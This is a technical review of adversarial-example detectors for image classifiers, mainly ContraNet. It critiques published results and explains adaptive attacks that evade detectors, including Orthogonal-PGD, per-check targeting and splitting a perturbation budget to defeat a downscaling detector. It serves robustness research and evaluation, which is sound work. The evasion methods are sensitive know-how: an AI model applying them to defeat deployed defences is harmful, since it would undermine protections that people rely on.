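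Yang and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0, which leaves the image almost exactly on the border between two classes. Reconstructing such an image with an autoencoder easily moves it back to its original class, so MagNet can detect it by comparing the predictions before and after reconstruction. A wrong label produced by PGD is more likely to remain after reconstruction, and a perturbation of 8/255 is too small to raise the reconstruction error much.

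Squeezing should also return a borderline image to its correct label, but feature squeezing can miss the attack even then. Suppose the classifier gives an attacked image a probability of 0.52 for the wrong class and 0.48 for the right one. If squeezing changes these to 0 and 1, each probability has moved by 0.52, so the score is 1.04. Xu and colleagues used a threshold of 1.14 on CIFAR-10, so their detector would accept the image.

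If the wrong class has probability p and the right class has the rest, the score can't exceed 2p. An attack with p below 0.57 therefore can't reach that threshold. A PGD image with p close to 1 can score almost 2.

This would account for much of the disagreement between the two papers. Yang and colleagues found that feature squeezing stopped about half of the Carlini-Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10, whereas Xu and colleagues had detected at least 98% with a classifier of the same type. In Xu's test, the classifier's average confidence in the wrong label was about 98%, so the images' scores could approach 2. Feature squeezing seems to work best against attacks of medium strength. Weaker attacks can't score high enough, and squeezing doesn't change the labels produced by much stronger ones, as Sharma and Chen showed.

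Two other results support this explanation. When Yang and colleagues lowered the false positive rate from 5% to 3%, feature squeezing's robust accuracy fell from 50.8% to 22.9% under Carlini-Wagner but only from 63.6% to 56.1% under PGD, so many of the Carlini-Wagner scores must have been just above the original threshold. Kaul and colleagues allowed 20% false positives, which requires a much lower threshold, and in their test feature squeezing did better against Carlini-Wagner than against PGD.

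The MNIST results are harder to explain. Feature squeezing caught 17.7% of Carlini-Wagner attacks, while in the test by Xu and colleagues it caught 98.2% of all attacks on digits. Even a borderline attack should easily exceed their threshold of 0.0029, and in their test one-bit rounding restored the right label on every L∞ Carlini-Wagner digit.

Yang and colleagues used a smaller classifier, with four layers instead of seven, but it was 99.8% accurate, so there is little reason to think squeezing would often disrupt its predictions. Feature squeezing caught 5.1% of EAD attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, about as many as rejecting 5% of images at random would catch.

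The fault may lie in the software, since Yang and colleagues rewrote some of the older detectors for a different programming library. The cure-lab download list includes trained models for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but not MNIST, which makes the MNIST results harder to check. Until someone repeats the test, those results are poor evidence against feature squeezing.

### A false positive rate of 3%

ContraNet's lead on CIFAR-10 depends heavily on the false positive rate allowed. Its robust accuracy drops by 9 to 12 percentage points when that rate goes from 5% to 3%, while MagNet's drops by about two points.

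| Attack on CIFAR-10 | ContraNet, 5% | ContraNet, 3% | MagNet, 5% | MagNet, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 90.6% | 81.6% | 74.1% | 72.6% |
| BIM | 91.5% | 81.3% | 61.4% | 59.9% |
| EAD | 86.6% | 74.1% | 75.4% | 73.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 89.5% | 78.4% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

At a 3% false positive rate, MagNet performs about as well as ContraNet against EAD and better against Carlini-Wagner. Yang and colleagues write that ContraNet leads every other method by a large margin on CIFAR-10, but at this setting it does so only against PGD and BIM. The comparison may overstate MagNet's performance if its real false positive rate was higher than stated.

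ContraNet's AUC on CIFAR-10 is about 0.98 for all four attacks, so this drop doesn't show up in the AUC. Yang and colleagues list no detection rates for false positive rates below 3%. A system that is rarely attacked would need a much lower false positive rate, and ContraNet's results at that rate could be much worse.

### Figures that cannot be right

Some of the published numbers contradict each other:

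- On CIFAR-10 under EAD, feature squeezing's robust accuracy rises from 49.8% at a false positive rate of 5% to 73.2% at 3%. A stricter limit means rejecting fewer images, so robust accuracy can't rise. The 73.2% is exactly MagNet's figure, and so is the matching TPR.
- Under PGD at 3%, Rectified Rejection has the same TPR as Trapdoor on all three datasets, to two decimal places.
- Trapdoor has the same robust accuracy under PGD and BIM on CIFAR-10, 58.55%. The BIM figure then rises to 72.08% at 3%.
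- Under Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10 at 5%, all four of the other detectors have a TPR identical to their robust accuracy. ContraNet's two figures differ.

These look like copying errors, and the preprint by Yang and colleagues contains them too. They mostly affect the 3% columns and the TPRs of the other detectors, so the robust accuracies in the first table are probably sound.

ContraNet's own figures have a smaller problem on CIFAR-10, where the impossible gap between its TPR and its robust accuracy is two to three points under all four attacks. This may be because the robust accuracy also covers images that the classifier mislabelled before the attack. These make up 4.5% of the test set, enough to produce a gap of that size.

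The stated attack limits are also doubtful. Yang and colleagues list an L1 limit of 8/255 for EAD. That would let it change one colour value of one pixel by eight levels out of 255, or spread that amount over the whole image. Yet they report that every attack fooled the undefended classifiers more than 98% of the time, so EAD must have made much larger changes.

Carlini-Wagner probably exceeded its limit too. Rectified Rejection's TPR and robust accuracy on GTSRB imply that PGD fooled the method's adversarially trained classifier on about 31% of images and Carlini-Wagner fooled it on about 98%. Two competent attacks with the same L∞ budget wouldn't normally differ so much. The comparison is therefore unfair to Rectified Rejection, whose classifier was trained to resist changes within a fixed budget.

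The 98% success rate for PGD on MNIST is wrong, since feature squeezing's scores imply that only about 4% of the attacks changed the label. The scores in that column are near-perfect mainly because the attack was weak.

### AutoAttack and adversarially trained classifiers

Yang and colleagues also combined ContraNet with each of four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers and tested the combinations with AutoAttack, again aimed only at the classifier. Adding ContraNet raised one classifier's robust accuracy from 57.1% to 85.0%. The smallest gain, from 64.5% to 80.3%, was for the classifier that was most robust without ContraNet.

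These gains are large, but they imply a lower detection rate than ContraNet had with an ordinary classifier. In the first case, AutoAttack left 42.9% of the images with a wrong label, and ContraNet's gain of 27.8 points means that it rejected about 65% of them. For the other three classifiers, it rejected between 45% and 62%. The classifiers would have mislabelled some of these images without any attack, and ContraNet seems to catch fewer mistakes of that kind. Attacks on adversarially trained classifiers also tend to add recognisable features of the wrong class, which would make the wrong label fit the picture better.

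Clean accuracy also rose, from 85.3% to 91.7% for the first classifier. ContraNet doesn't correct labels, so the increase means that it rejected misclassified images making up at least 6.4% of the clean set.

BEYOND does about as well in the same kind of test without regenerating images. It raised the robust accuracy of four adversarially trained classifiers from 62.2–66.2% to 81.3–84.4%. The two tests used different versions of the classifiers, so small differences between their results mean little.

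He and colleagues reported in a 2022 version of the BEYOND paper that, with an ordinary classifier, BEYOND caught 82.8% of PGD attacks, 91.5% of Carlini-Wagner attacks and 93.4% of AutoAttack images on CIFAR-10. At the same false positive rate and budget, ContraNet caught about 92.5% of both PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks. ContraNet therefore had a clear advantage only against PGD, the attack it had trained on. These results give little reason to think that a detector must generate a new image to catch a wrong label.

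### Tests by other researchers

*PASA* (2024) introduces a detector that adds random noise to an image and measures two changes, one in the classifier's raw scores and one in how much each pixel contributes to the label. It includes MagNet and feature squeezing in its tests. These are the AUCs for PGD attacks on a ResNet classifier for CIFAR-10:

| Budget | Feature squeezing | MagNet | PASA |
|---|---|---|---|
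| 8/255 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| 16/255 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 32/255 | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 64/255 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

MagNet improved steadily as the perturbation grew, as expected of a detector based on reconstruction error. At the usual budget of 8/255, it was little better than guessing and did much worse than in the ContraNet paper. There, Yang and colleagues reported a TPR of 76.7% at a false positive rate of 5%, which means an AUC of at least 0.73. *PASA* describes MagNet as using reconstruction error alone, so the test probably left out MagNet's detectors that compare predictions.

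An AUC below 0.5 means that feature squeezing tended to give attacked images lower scores than clean ones. *PASA* suggests this happens because a strong attack moves a colour image so far into the wrong class that noise barely affects the prediction, while many clean images lie closer to a border between classes.

The same table casts some doubt on this result. It includes a detector called TWS, which treats an image as suspicious when noise does not change the prediction, the opposite of feature squeezing's rule. If attacked images had the more stable predictions, TWS should have done well, but its AUC was about 0.14 at every budget. Smoothing and noise might affect these images in opposite ways, or one of the detectors might have been scored backwards.

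Under Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0, feature squeezing had an AUC of 0.84 on the same classifier. This is compatible with its poor TPR in the ContraNet paper, because an adversarial image with a score of about 1 scores higher than most clean images, which gives a good AUC, but can still fall below the threshold that only 5% of clean images exceed.

Each of these comparisons comes from a paper introducing a new detector, and on CIFAR-10 the new detector had the best average result every time. Another such paper, *Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System* (2024), reports an average AUC of 97.8% for its method and 91.1% for the best of seven others. Researchers have more reason to tune their own detector than the older ones. *PASA*, for example, chose the amount of noise by checking which setting detected attacks best.

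Independent results for ContraNet are harder to find. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) lists it in a comparison under adaptive attacks, but all eight of its ContraNet figures are identical to those Yang and colleagues had published for ContraNet combined with an adversarially trained classifier, so they appear to be copied rather than newly measured. The evidence that ContraNet works against attackers who do not know about the detector still seems to come entirely from its developers.

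## ContraNet against attackers who know it

The ContraNet results so far come from attackers who ignored the detector. Yang and colleagues designed it for a stronger attacker, who knows the classifier, the encoder, the generator and all three checks. This attacker lacks only the two discriminators, which help train the generator but aren't used in the deployed detector.

Yang and colleagues argue that such an attack tends to undo itself, which they call "self-defeat". Suppose the attacker wants a photograph of a car to be labelled "horse". ContraNet generates a horse using the car's colours and texture, and accepts the photograph only if it matches that horse. SSIM requires a similar pattern of light and dark, the deep metric model requires similar content, and the realism check requires a convincing synthesis. An image that passes all three checks should look like a horse, so the label would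 be correct. Frosst and colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion from their R-BIM attack on capsule networks.

The argument assumes that the synthesis always shows the target class and that the checks accept only images that a person would agree match it. The second assumption is doubtful because the deep metric model is a neural network, and an attacker may be able to fool it with changes that people can't see.

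### Combining the losses

An adaptive attacker can look for a perturbation δ that minimises a weighted sum:

classifier loss(x + δ, t) + λ · detector loss(x + δ, t)

The classifier loss falls as the target label t becomes more probable. The detector loss falls as the image gets closer to passing ContraNet's checks, and λ sets the balance between the two losses. The attacker chooses t in advance, so it doesn't matter that no gradient passes through argmax.

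Yang and colleagues built the detector loss from up to four terms: one for each check and one for the L2 distance between the image and its synthesis. They tried several combinations in targeted PGD attacks, with λ = 1, 200 steps and L∞ budgets from 0.01 to 0.5. The most effective combination depended on the budget:

| Budget | Most effective detector loss |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | deep metric model alone |
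| Above 0.1 | deep metric model and realism check |
| Largest budgets | all three checks, with or without the L2 distance |

Attacking one check can work better than attacking all three at once, even though an image has to pass all three, because their loss terms can push the same pixel in opposite directions. Suppose that brightening a pixel would help against the deep metric model, with a gradient of strength 2, while darkening it would help against the realism check, with strength 3. The summed gradient favours darkening, so PGD darkens the pixel by a full step. If the image already passes the realism check, that step gains nothing and makes the deep metric model harder to fool.

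At small perturbation budgets, the other two checks reject few images, so an attacker can mostly ignore them. Above 0.1, the distortion starts to trigger them, and fooling the deep metric model alone brings no further gain.

### The adaptive Carlini-Wagner test

Yang and colleagues also added these terms to the Carlini-Wagner attack and ran it for 1,000 steps. ContraNet's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 55.3% to 56.4% across six versions of the attack, and was lowest when they included all four terms.

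These results are so similar that they cast doubt on the attack. Targeting only the realism check gave 56.4%, and targeting only the deep metric model gave 56.3%, although the deep metric model accounts for nearly all detections when the changes are small. Yang and colleagues suggest that the other terms matter little because Carlini-Wagner keeps its changes small. That doesn't explain why targeting the most important check also made almost no difference.

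They also state no limit on the size of the change in this test. Without a limit, a competent attack should almost always have succeeded, as with Defense-GAN, because it could turn the image into an ordinary photograph of the target class, and ContraNet accepts about 95% of those. The attack may have fallen short because the standard version keeps the smallest change that fools the classifier. Unless the search also requires the image to pass the detector, it will discard larger changes that would have passed. The 55.3% is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

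### Orthogonal-PGD

Adding two losses together causes a more general problem, which Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) call "perturbation waste" in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. An attack can use up its perturbation budget pushing an image far past the point where the detector accepts it, while the classifier still labels it correctly.

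Suppose an image fools the classifier when a number m falls below zero, and passes the detector when a number s does. The attack can reach either of these points:

| | m | s | Sum | Attack succeeds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 1 | −6 | −5 | no |
| Image B | −1 | −1 | −2 | yes |

An attack that minimises the sum selects image A, which fails. A smaller λ would correct this, but the right value differs from image to image and isn't known beforehand. It can also change during the search, so that no single value works throughout. Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet had avoided part of the problem by penalising detector scores only above the threshold.

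Ordinary PGD does not have this difficulty, because it minimises one loss under a simple limit on the size of the change. A detector adds a second, complicated condition. Bryniarski and colleagues work on one condition at a time, and they give two versions of this method.

The selective version checks the classifier's current label before each step. If the label isn't yet the target, the step is meant to lower the classifier loss; otherwise, it is meant to lower the detector's score.

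The selective version can go back and forth without getting anywhere, because a step that helps against the classifier may undo progress against the detector. The orthogonal version removes the part of each step that would do this. If a is the gradient of the classifier loss and b is the gradient of the detector's score, a step on the classifier follows

a − (a · b / ‖b‖²) b

For example, let a = (4, 3) and b = (−5, 0). Moving against a lowers the classifier loss at a rate of 25 but raises the detector's score at a rate of 20. The formula gives (0, 3). Moving against that lowers the classifier loss at a rate of only 9 but, for a small enough step, leaves the detector's score unchanged, so the attack doesn't undo its progress against the detector.

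### Results on four earlier detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues tested the attack on Trapdoor and three other detectors that nobody had yet broken. Dense Layer Analysis (DLA) trains a second network to recognise attacks from the classifier's internal activations. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) compares the classifier with a copy that first transforms the image, and SPAM checks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels.

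The table gives the share of attacks that reached a randomly chosen target label and passed the detector, at a false positive rate of 5%. The test of SPAM used ImageNet and the others used CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Highest success its inventors reported | Orthogonal, budget 0.01 | Selective, budget 0.01 | Best result, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoor | 2% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| DLA | 13% | 37.4% | 83.0% | 100% |
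| SID | 9% | 93.1% | 91.1% | 100% |
| SPAM | 3% | 98.8% | not run | 100% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, all four detectors had a robust accuracy of 0%. The selective version of the attack did more than twice as well as the orthogonal version against DLA at the small budget, but the orthogonal version did much better against Trapdoor when the detector could reject half of all clean images.

Bryniarski and colleagues sent their Trapdoor and DLA images to the detectors' inventors, who confirmed that the attacks worked. Their SPAM result is slightly less direct, because they rebuilt that detector themselves and replaced its final decision step with a small neural network. They also warn against applying their attack method blindly, since a good attack has to fit the design of the defence.

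### ContraNet under Orthogonal-PGD

Yang and colleagues ran both versions of Orthogonal-PGD against ContraNet on CIFAR-10. The two gave nearly identical results, so the table shows only the orthogonal version. The first two columns of numbers use a false positive rate of 5%.

| What the attack on the detector targets | Robust accuracy, budget 0.01 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255, 50% false positives |
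|---|---|---|---|
| All four loss terms | 85.4% | 63.7% | 83.0% |
| Deep metric model only | 79.3% | 38.1% | 77.9% |
| Deep metric model only, with an adversarially trained classifier | 93.7% | 89.8% | 94.7% |

ContraNet resisted attackers who knew about it much better than the four earlier detectors did, but such an attacker still succeeded 62% of the time by targeting its deep metric model. Its robust accuracy was 90.6% against PGD with the same budget when the attacker was unaware of it.

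The last column shows that many attacks passed by a wide margin. Even when ContraNet was strict enough to reject half of all clean images, 22% of attacks got through.

The comparison with the other detectors isn't quite even. Yang and colleagues, who invented ContraNet, tested it themselves. They took the 0% figures for the other detectors from Bryniarski and colleagues, who were trying to break those detectors and adapted the attack to each one.

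A stronger attack may have been possible. The attack on all four terms included the L2 distance between the image and its synthesis, which ContraNet doesn't check when it is in use, so reducing that distance was partly wasted effort. More importantly, Orthogonal-PGD kept the classifier loss separate from the detector loss but left the detector loss as a sum. The attack could therefore waste effort on checks the image already passed, just as the method was meant to prevent between classifier and detector. Extending the selective rule to each check could reduce this waste. The attack would target the deep metric model until the image passed it, and turn to the realism check or SSIM only if one of them rejected the image. Yang and colleagues didn't report such an attack, so 38.1% is better read as an upper limit on ContraNet's robustness in this setting.

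The choice of target also matters. Bryniarski and colleagues used random target labels and note that untargeted attacks are far easier. Yang and colleagues don't say whether their Orthogonal-PGD attacks were targeted. If they were, an attacker who didn't care which wrong label resulted would have done better than 62%.

The number of steps is also uncertain. The paper reports 1,000 steps for every Orthogonal-PGD test, but cure-lab's instructions published with the code offer a choice of 200 or 40. If the published figures came from the shorter runs, a longer attack might lower them.

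### Nearly orthogonal gradients

Yang and colleagues looked into why the two versions of the attack performed alike and found that the gradients of the classifier and of ContraNet were almost at right angles. The orthogonal version therefore has almost nothing to remove, so both versions take similar steps.

They also suggest that it explains why fooling the classifier and ContraNet together is difficult. This is less convincing, because angles close to 90 degrees are expected by chance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and two random directions in that many dimensions are nearly always close to orthogonal, with a typical cosine of about 0.02.

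Gradients at right angles also make the attacker's task easier than opposing gradients would. If fooling the classifier and fooling the detector each took an L2 change of 1, and the two changes were at right angles, the combined change would have an L2 size of √2, or about 1.41. With opposing gradients, each change would partly cancel the other.

### Do successful attacks change what the picture shows?

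Yang and colleagues support the self-defeat argument with images from adaptive attacks at budgets from 0.01 to 0.5, shown next to their syntheses. The images look more like the target class as the budget grows, but the class changes visibly only at large budgets. In a comparison they discuss at length, the attacks aim for the label "cat" with a budget of 0.4, about 13 times the usual 8/255 and enough for an attacker to redraw most of a picture. The comparison is between two classifiers that both have ContraNet, so it doesn't show how cat-like the images would have been without the detector.

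The results at 8/255 are a better test, because an image of a car still shows a car after changes of that size. If a typical pixel value differs by 0.2 between a photograph of a car and one of a horse, the two are an L2 distance of 11.1 apart, more than six times as far as this budget lets an attacker move an image. Under the self-defeat argument, almost no attack should pass ContraNet at 8/255, but about 62% did.

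Some of these successes may involve classes that already look alike, such as cats and dogs, where a small change could make the correct label unclear. But such pairs can't account for most of the successes if the targets were chosen at random. If every class had two close look-alikes among the nine wrong labels, only 22% of the targets would be look-alikes.

The successful attacks may have changed some details towards the target class without changing the object. Yang and colleagues didn't ask people to label the successful images, although Qin and colleagues had done this for their capsule network. Labelling would have tested the argument directly at the budgets that matter.

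### The weakness of the learned comparison

Either of the two assumptions behind self-defeat could have failed. The attack might have altered the encoder's 80 numbers so that the generator no longer drew the target class, or the deep metric model might have accepted a car as a match for a synthesized horse. Yang and colleagues argue that a small perturbation can hardly break the link between the label and the synthesis. If they are right, the deep metric model failed. The attack worked best when it targeted that model alone, which suggests the same explanation, although that attack's gradients also pass through the generator.

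The result also shows that neither of the other two checks offers much protection at ordinary budgets once the deep metric model has failed, even though Yang and colleagues had expected the realism check to resist adaptive attacks. In the strongest test at 8/255, the attacker didn't try to satisfy the realism check or SSIM, and 62% of the images passed both anyway. The two checks together therefore rejected at most 38% of the attacks, and some of that 38% failed for other reasons.

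ContraNet's main improvement over DARCCC is that it compares learned features instead of pixels. This is also its main weakness, because a small perturbation that barely changes pixel distances can change learned features a great deal, as it does in the classifier. A person can still see that a picture of a car contradicts the label "horse", but ContraNet relies on a neural network to detect the contradiction, and the attacker can fool that network too.

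Yang and colleagues trained the deep metric model on some PGD images, but they don't describe training it on images optimised to fool the model itself, as adversarial training would require.

### Adding an adversarially trained classifier

ContraNet's best result at 8/255 is 89.8% robust accuracy, achieved with an adversarially trained classifier. It is hard to say how much of this is due to ContraNet, because Yang and colleagues give no result for that classifier alone under the same attack.

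A rough calculation suggests that ContraNet's share could be small. Nearly all the attacks on the ordinary classifier presumably fooled it, and ContraNet let through about 62% of them. If detection was no better with the adversarially trained classifier, and ContraNet let through the same fraction, the overall success rate of 10.2% would mean that the attack fooled that classifier on 10.2/61.9, or about 16%, of the images. That is plausible, because the same classifier mislabelled 43% of images under AutoAttack, where any wrong label counted as a success, and forcing one particular label is harder.

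The adversarially trained classifier and the detector may also reinforce each other. An attack has to make larger or more meaningful changes to fool this classifier, which leaves less of its budget for fooling the detector. Yang and colleagues found that, at large budgets, attacked images looked more like the target class with this classifier than with the ordinary one. But above a budget of about 0.1, ContraNet's robust accuracy tended to be higher with the ordinary classifier. They attribute the combination's lower score partly to the formula, which counts an attack as successful even when the image has come to look like a cat and is labelled "cat".

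### BEYOND under the same attack

BEYOND checks whether 50 altered copies of an image get the classifier's label and have features similar to the original's. In the 2022 version of their paper, He and colleagues tested BEYOND against Orthogonal-PGD on CIFAR-10 but left ContraNet out of the results table.

| Detector, at 5% false positives | Budget 0.01 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| BEYOND | 88.4% | 13.8% |
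| ContraNet, attack on the deep metric model | 79.3% | 38.1% |
| BEYOND, adversarially trained classifier | 96.3% | 94.5% |
| ContraNet, adversarially trained classifier | 93.7% | 89.8% |

BEYOND did better at the small budget but much worse at the usual one. As with ContraNet, it is unclear how much of the increase from 13.8% to 94.5% came from the adversarially trained classifier rather than the detector. If BEYOND caught the same share of attacks with both classifiers, the attack must have fooled the adversarially trained one only about 6% of the time. He et al. also don't report the result for that classifier alone.

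The BEYOND paper argues that the detector resists adaptive attacks because an attacker needs a large perturbation to change the labels of all the copies, but a small one to keep their features similar. As evidence, it reports how often the gradients for these two goals conflict, with rates between about 49% and 56% in one series of tests. If this means the share of values where the two gradients have opposite signs, unrelated gradients would conflict at about half of them by chance, so the rates are weak evidence of a special conflict. Any such conflict also didn't protect BEYOND at 8/255.

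Their own adaptive attack, which added the two goals together with a weight α, also appears to have been much weaker than Orthogonal-PGD. On CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, BEYOND's AUC stayed at or above 88% at all six weights they tried, so testing with this attack alone would have made the detector look robust.

### Adversarially trained detectors

If a detector fails because an attacker can fool its neural network, an obvious response is to train that network on the attacks that fool it. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* does this with a method called RADAR and leaves the classifier unchanged. The detector is an ordinary image network with two outputs, clean and adversarial. It doesn't reconstruct anything or use the predicted label. Training takes two stages:

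1. Train the detector to tell clean images from PGD images aimed at the classifier.
2. Attack the classifier and detector together with Orthogonal-PGD, add the resulting images to each training batch, and continue training. Repeat this for 20 passes through the data, so that the attacks keep up with the detector.

The results for the first-stage detectors show how little a test can reveal when the attacker doesn't know about the detector. On CIFAR-10, all six detectors had an AUC of 1.00 against PGD. Under Orthogonal-PGD, four of them had an AUC of 0.00, which means they rated practically every attacked image as less suspicious than every clean one. Orthogonal-PGD fooled both the classifier and the detector on 84% of images on average.

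With a budget of 16/255, that fell to about 1% after the second stage. At 8/255, RADAR had a robust accuracy of 99.8%, higher than any figure for ContraNet. Detectors trained with one classifier also worked against attacks that targeted a different classifier.

There are strong reasons to doubt that the detectors are this robust. RADAR's detectors generally did better as the attacker's budget grew. This can't be true against the best possible attack, because an attacker who may change each value by 16/255 can also make a smaller change. The orthogonal attack succeeded on up to 17% of images for one combination of detector, dataset and budget, but never on more than 5% at 16/255. At that budget, it must have missed adversarial images that were within its limits.

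A likely explanation is that the attacker tended to use its whole budget, which left a visible trace that the detector could learn. Its step size in training was 0.03, almost half the budget of 16/255, so the search was also coarse. After adversarial training, the attacker's loss levelled off at a high value within a few steps. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* takes this as a sign of resilience, but a stuck search would produce the same plateau.

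The tests also used the same kind of attack as the training. A convincing evaluation would take small steps from several random starting points, keep the smallest change that works, and include attacks that don't need gradients. Near-perfect detection would also be surprising because robust detection is closely linked to robust classification, and no robust classification method comes near 99.8% at this budget on CIFAR-10.

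### The missing independent test

ContraNet seems to have had no independent adaptive test since its publication in 2022. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* copies figures for the version with an adversarially trained classifier but labels them only "ContraNet". This makes the detector look far more robust than it was with an ordinary classifier, where it scored 38.1%.

Other defences have often done much worse when independent researchers tested them. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) devised a check for weak attacks. They modify a defended network slightly so that every image definitely has an adversarial example nearby, then run the attack from the defence's original evaluation, which must succeed if it is competent. The attacks used to evaluate 11 of 13 published defences failed this check. A version for ContraNet could show whether the 38% of attacks that failed did so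 because no adversarial example existed nearby or because they were too weak to find one.

Acceptance at a leading conference is weak evidence that a defence is robust. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes a defence whose evaluation code contained a bug. Changing one line reduced its accuracy under attack to 0%.

An independent test of ContraNet should be fairly easy to run, because cure-lab has published trained CIFAR-10 models and code for the PGD, Carlini-Wagner and Orthogonal-PGD attacks. An outsider could start with these attacks and improve them.

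Language models could now do much of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) is a benchmark in which they write attacks on published defences. It covers 46 defence papers, including those on feature squeezing, MagNet and Trapdoor, but not ContraNet's. In early 2025, the best model cut accuracy to less than half its original level for 11 of 51 real implementations. Its most common difficulty was getting old research code to run in a form it could attack. Language models have since become much better at programming.

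## Large images, similar classes and captions

ContraNet's main tests used images of 32 by 32 pixels and at most 43 classes. Many systems handle larger photographs and far more labels. Yang and colleagues ran a few tests on larger images, all with attackers who didn't know about the detector.

### Ten broad classes at 256 by 256 pixels

Related ImageNet classes were merged into ten broad ones, each with 4,800 training images and 200 test images, and a new version of ContraNet was trained on them. The classifier, a ResNet50, labelled 99% of the test images correctly, and clean accuracy with ContraNet was 95%. The table gives results at a false positive rate of 5%.

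| Attack | TPR | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 94.2% | 93.9% | 90.6% |
| BIM | 92.6% | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| EAD | 96.2% | 95.8% | 86.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.1% | 95.8% | 89.5% |

Yang and colleagues credit the improvement over CIFAR-10 to better images and a larger model. The choice of classes may matter just as much. CIFAR-10 includes similar classes, such as cats and dogs or cars and trucks, whereas merging similar classes removes many such pairs, so almost any wrong label clearly contradicts the picture.

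The full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes would be much harder. More than a hundred of them are dog breeds, so an attacker who accepts any wrong label could often change the label from one breed to another. The synthesis would still show a dog much like the one in the photograph. ContraNet would also have to learn each class from about 1,300 training images instead of 4,800. The test is good evidence that the method works on larger images, but not that it works with many classes.

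### Shrinking the image for the detector

An option that takes less compute is to run the classifier at full resolution and give ContraNet a shrunken copy of the image along with the classifier's label. Yang and colleagues tried this on ImageNet-CINIC, a set of ImageNet photographs with classes similar to those of CIFAR-10, using 224 by 224 pixel images for the classifier and 32 by 32 for ContraNet. They reused the encoder and generator from CIFAR-10 and retrained only the deep metric model, for 15 passes through the data.

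Robust accuracy was between 85.4% and 86.3% for the four attacks. In a similar test on German and Belgian traffic signs, it was about 93%.

Shrinking an image from 224 to 32 pixels per side probably removes much of the perturbation. Each 7-by-7 block becomes a single pixel. If that pixel is the average of all 49 values, and the perturbation moved each value up or down by 8/255 at random, the typical remaining change is only about 1/255. More may survive in practice, because real perturbations aren't random and some resizing methods don't average the whole block.

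Even so, ContraNet still caught about 87% of the attacks on ImageNet-CINIC, which is some of the better evidence that it responds to the wrong label and not only to traces of the attack. But a small second classifier running on the shrunken image might perform as well.

Shrinking gives less protection against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could split a budget of 8/255 in half. Using one half to move all 49 values in a block by 4/255 in the same direction moves the shrunken pixel by 4/255, which helps fool the detector. The other half can form a fine pattern that averages to zero within each block, so it affects the classifier but disappears from the detector's copy. On CIFAR-10, the only dataset on which Yang and colleagues ran their adaptive attacks, the classifier and detector received the same pixels, so the attacker couldn't separate the two tasks this way.

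### What regeneration costs

ContraNet uses 4.65 billion operations for a 32-by-32 image, about 17 times as many as the DenseNet169 classifier it protects. The generator accounts for 82% of ContraNet's operations. ContraNet still uses fewer operations than the adversarially trained classifiers in the same tests, which use 5.25 or 38.78 billion.

The published size of ContraNet is less certain, because its four parts add up to 18.64 million parameters but the printed total is 10.35 million, close to the 10.41 million of the encoder and generator alone. Yang and colleagues also write that ContraNet uses 31.99% of the operations and has 40.63% of the parameters of a ResNet152. Their table implies about 40% of the operations and, using the 18.64 million sum, 31% of the parameters. They seem to have swapped the two percentages, and the comparison with ResNet152 supports that sum over the printed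 total.

Larger images need far more computation. By the paper's figures, the 32-pixel version needs 4.25% of the operations of the 256-pixel version, so the larger one would need about 109 billion operations. If that pair of percentages was swapped too, it would need about 46 billion.

The other approaches range from much cheaper to far more expensive:

| Method, for one CIFAR-10 image | Approximate extra operations |
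|---|---|
| MagNet | 0.3 billion |
| Feature squeezing, three copies | 0.8 billion |
| ContraNet | 4.65 billion |
| Diffusion purification, 100 steps | hundreds of billions |

Only ContraNet's figure comes from a published count. MagNet's autoencoder is small, so most of the method's computation is one more run of the classifier. Even if each step of diffusion purification took no more computation than one run of ContraNet's generator, 100 steps would take 383 billion operations, about 80 times ContraNet's total.

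### When similar classes matter

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that ContraNet has trouble with classes that look alike, such as dog breeds, because the images it synthesizes for different labels can be very similar. They argue that this is usually not a security problem, since mistaking one breed for another does little harm. In their view, a class that needs protection, such as a stop sign, should be easy to distinguish from the others, because otherwise the classifier might confuse them even without an attack.

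The reply is reasonable for dogs, but similar-looking things can have very different consequences. Some poisonous mushrooms closely resemble edible ones, and a harmless growth can look a lot like a cancer. Yang and colleagues themselves name medical diagnosis as an area where attacks could be dangerous. An attacker with a particular goal would choose the most harmful label that the detector can't distinguish from the right one.

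A classifier may also distinguish classes reliably by details that the detector loses. For example, it might tell two skin conditions apart at 224 pixels by a texture that vanishes at 32 pixels. The images ContraNet synthesizes for the two labels would then match the shrunken photograph about equally well, even though the classifier rarely confuses the two conditions on clean images.

Traffic signs are a more encouraging case. Several speed-limit signs differ only in their numbers, yet ContraNet stopped nearly all the unaware attacks on GTSRB. But signs have standard designs, which makes them easier to regenerate than mushrooms or skin. Yang and colleagues don't give results for individual pairs of classes, so detection could still fail on a few pairs despite the high average.

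### Attacks that leave no contradiction

An image-scaling attack targets the program that resizes a picture before classification. Suppose the program shrinks an image by keeping one pixel from each 7-by-7 block. An attacker can change those pixels, about 2% of the total, so that the large picture still looks like a car while the small one shows a horse. The classifier correctly labels the small picture "horse", and ContraNet generates a horse that matches it.

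Yang and colleagues concede that ContraNet can't detect this, since the classifier's label matches the picture it received. They note that the defender can fix the resizing step separately. For example, averaging the whole block would give each altered pixel only 1/49 of the weight.

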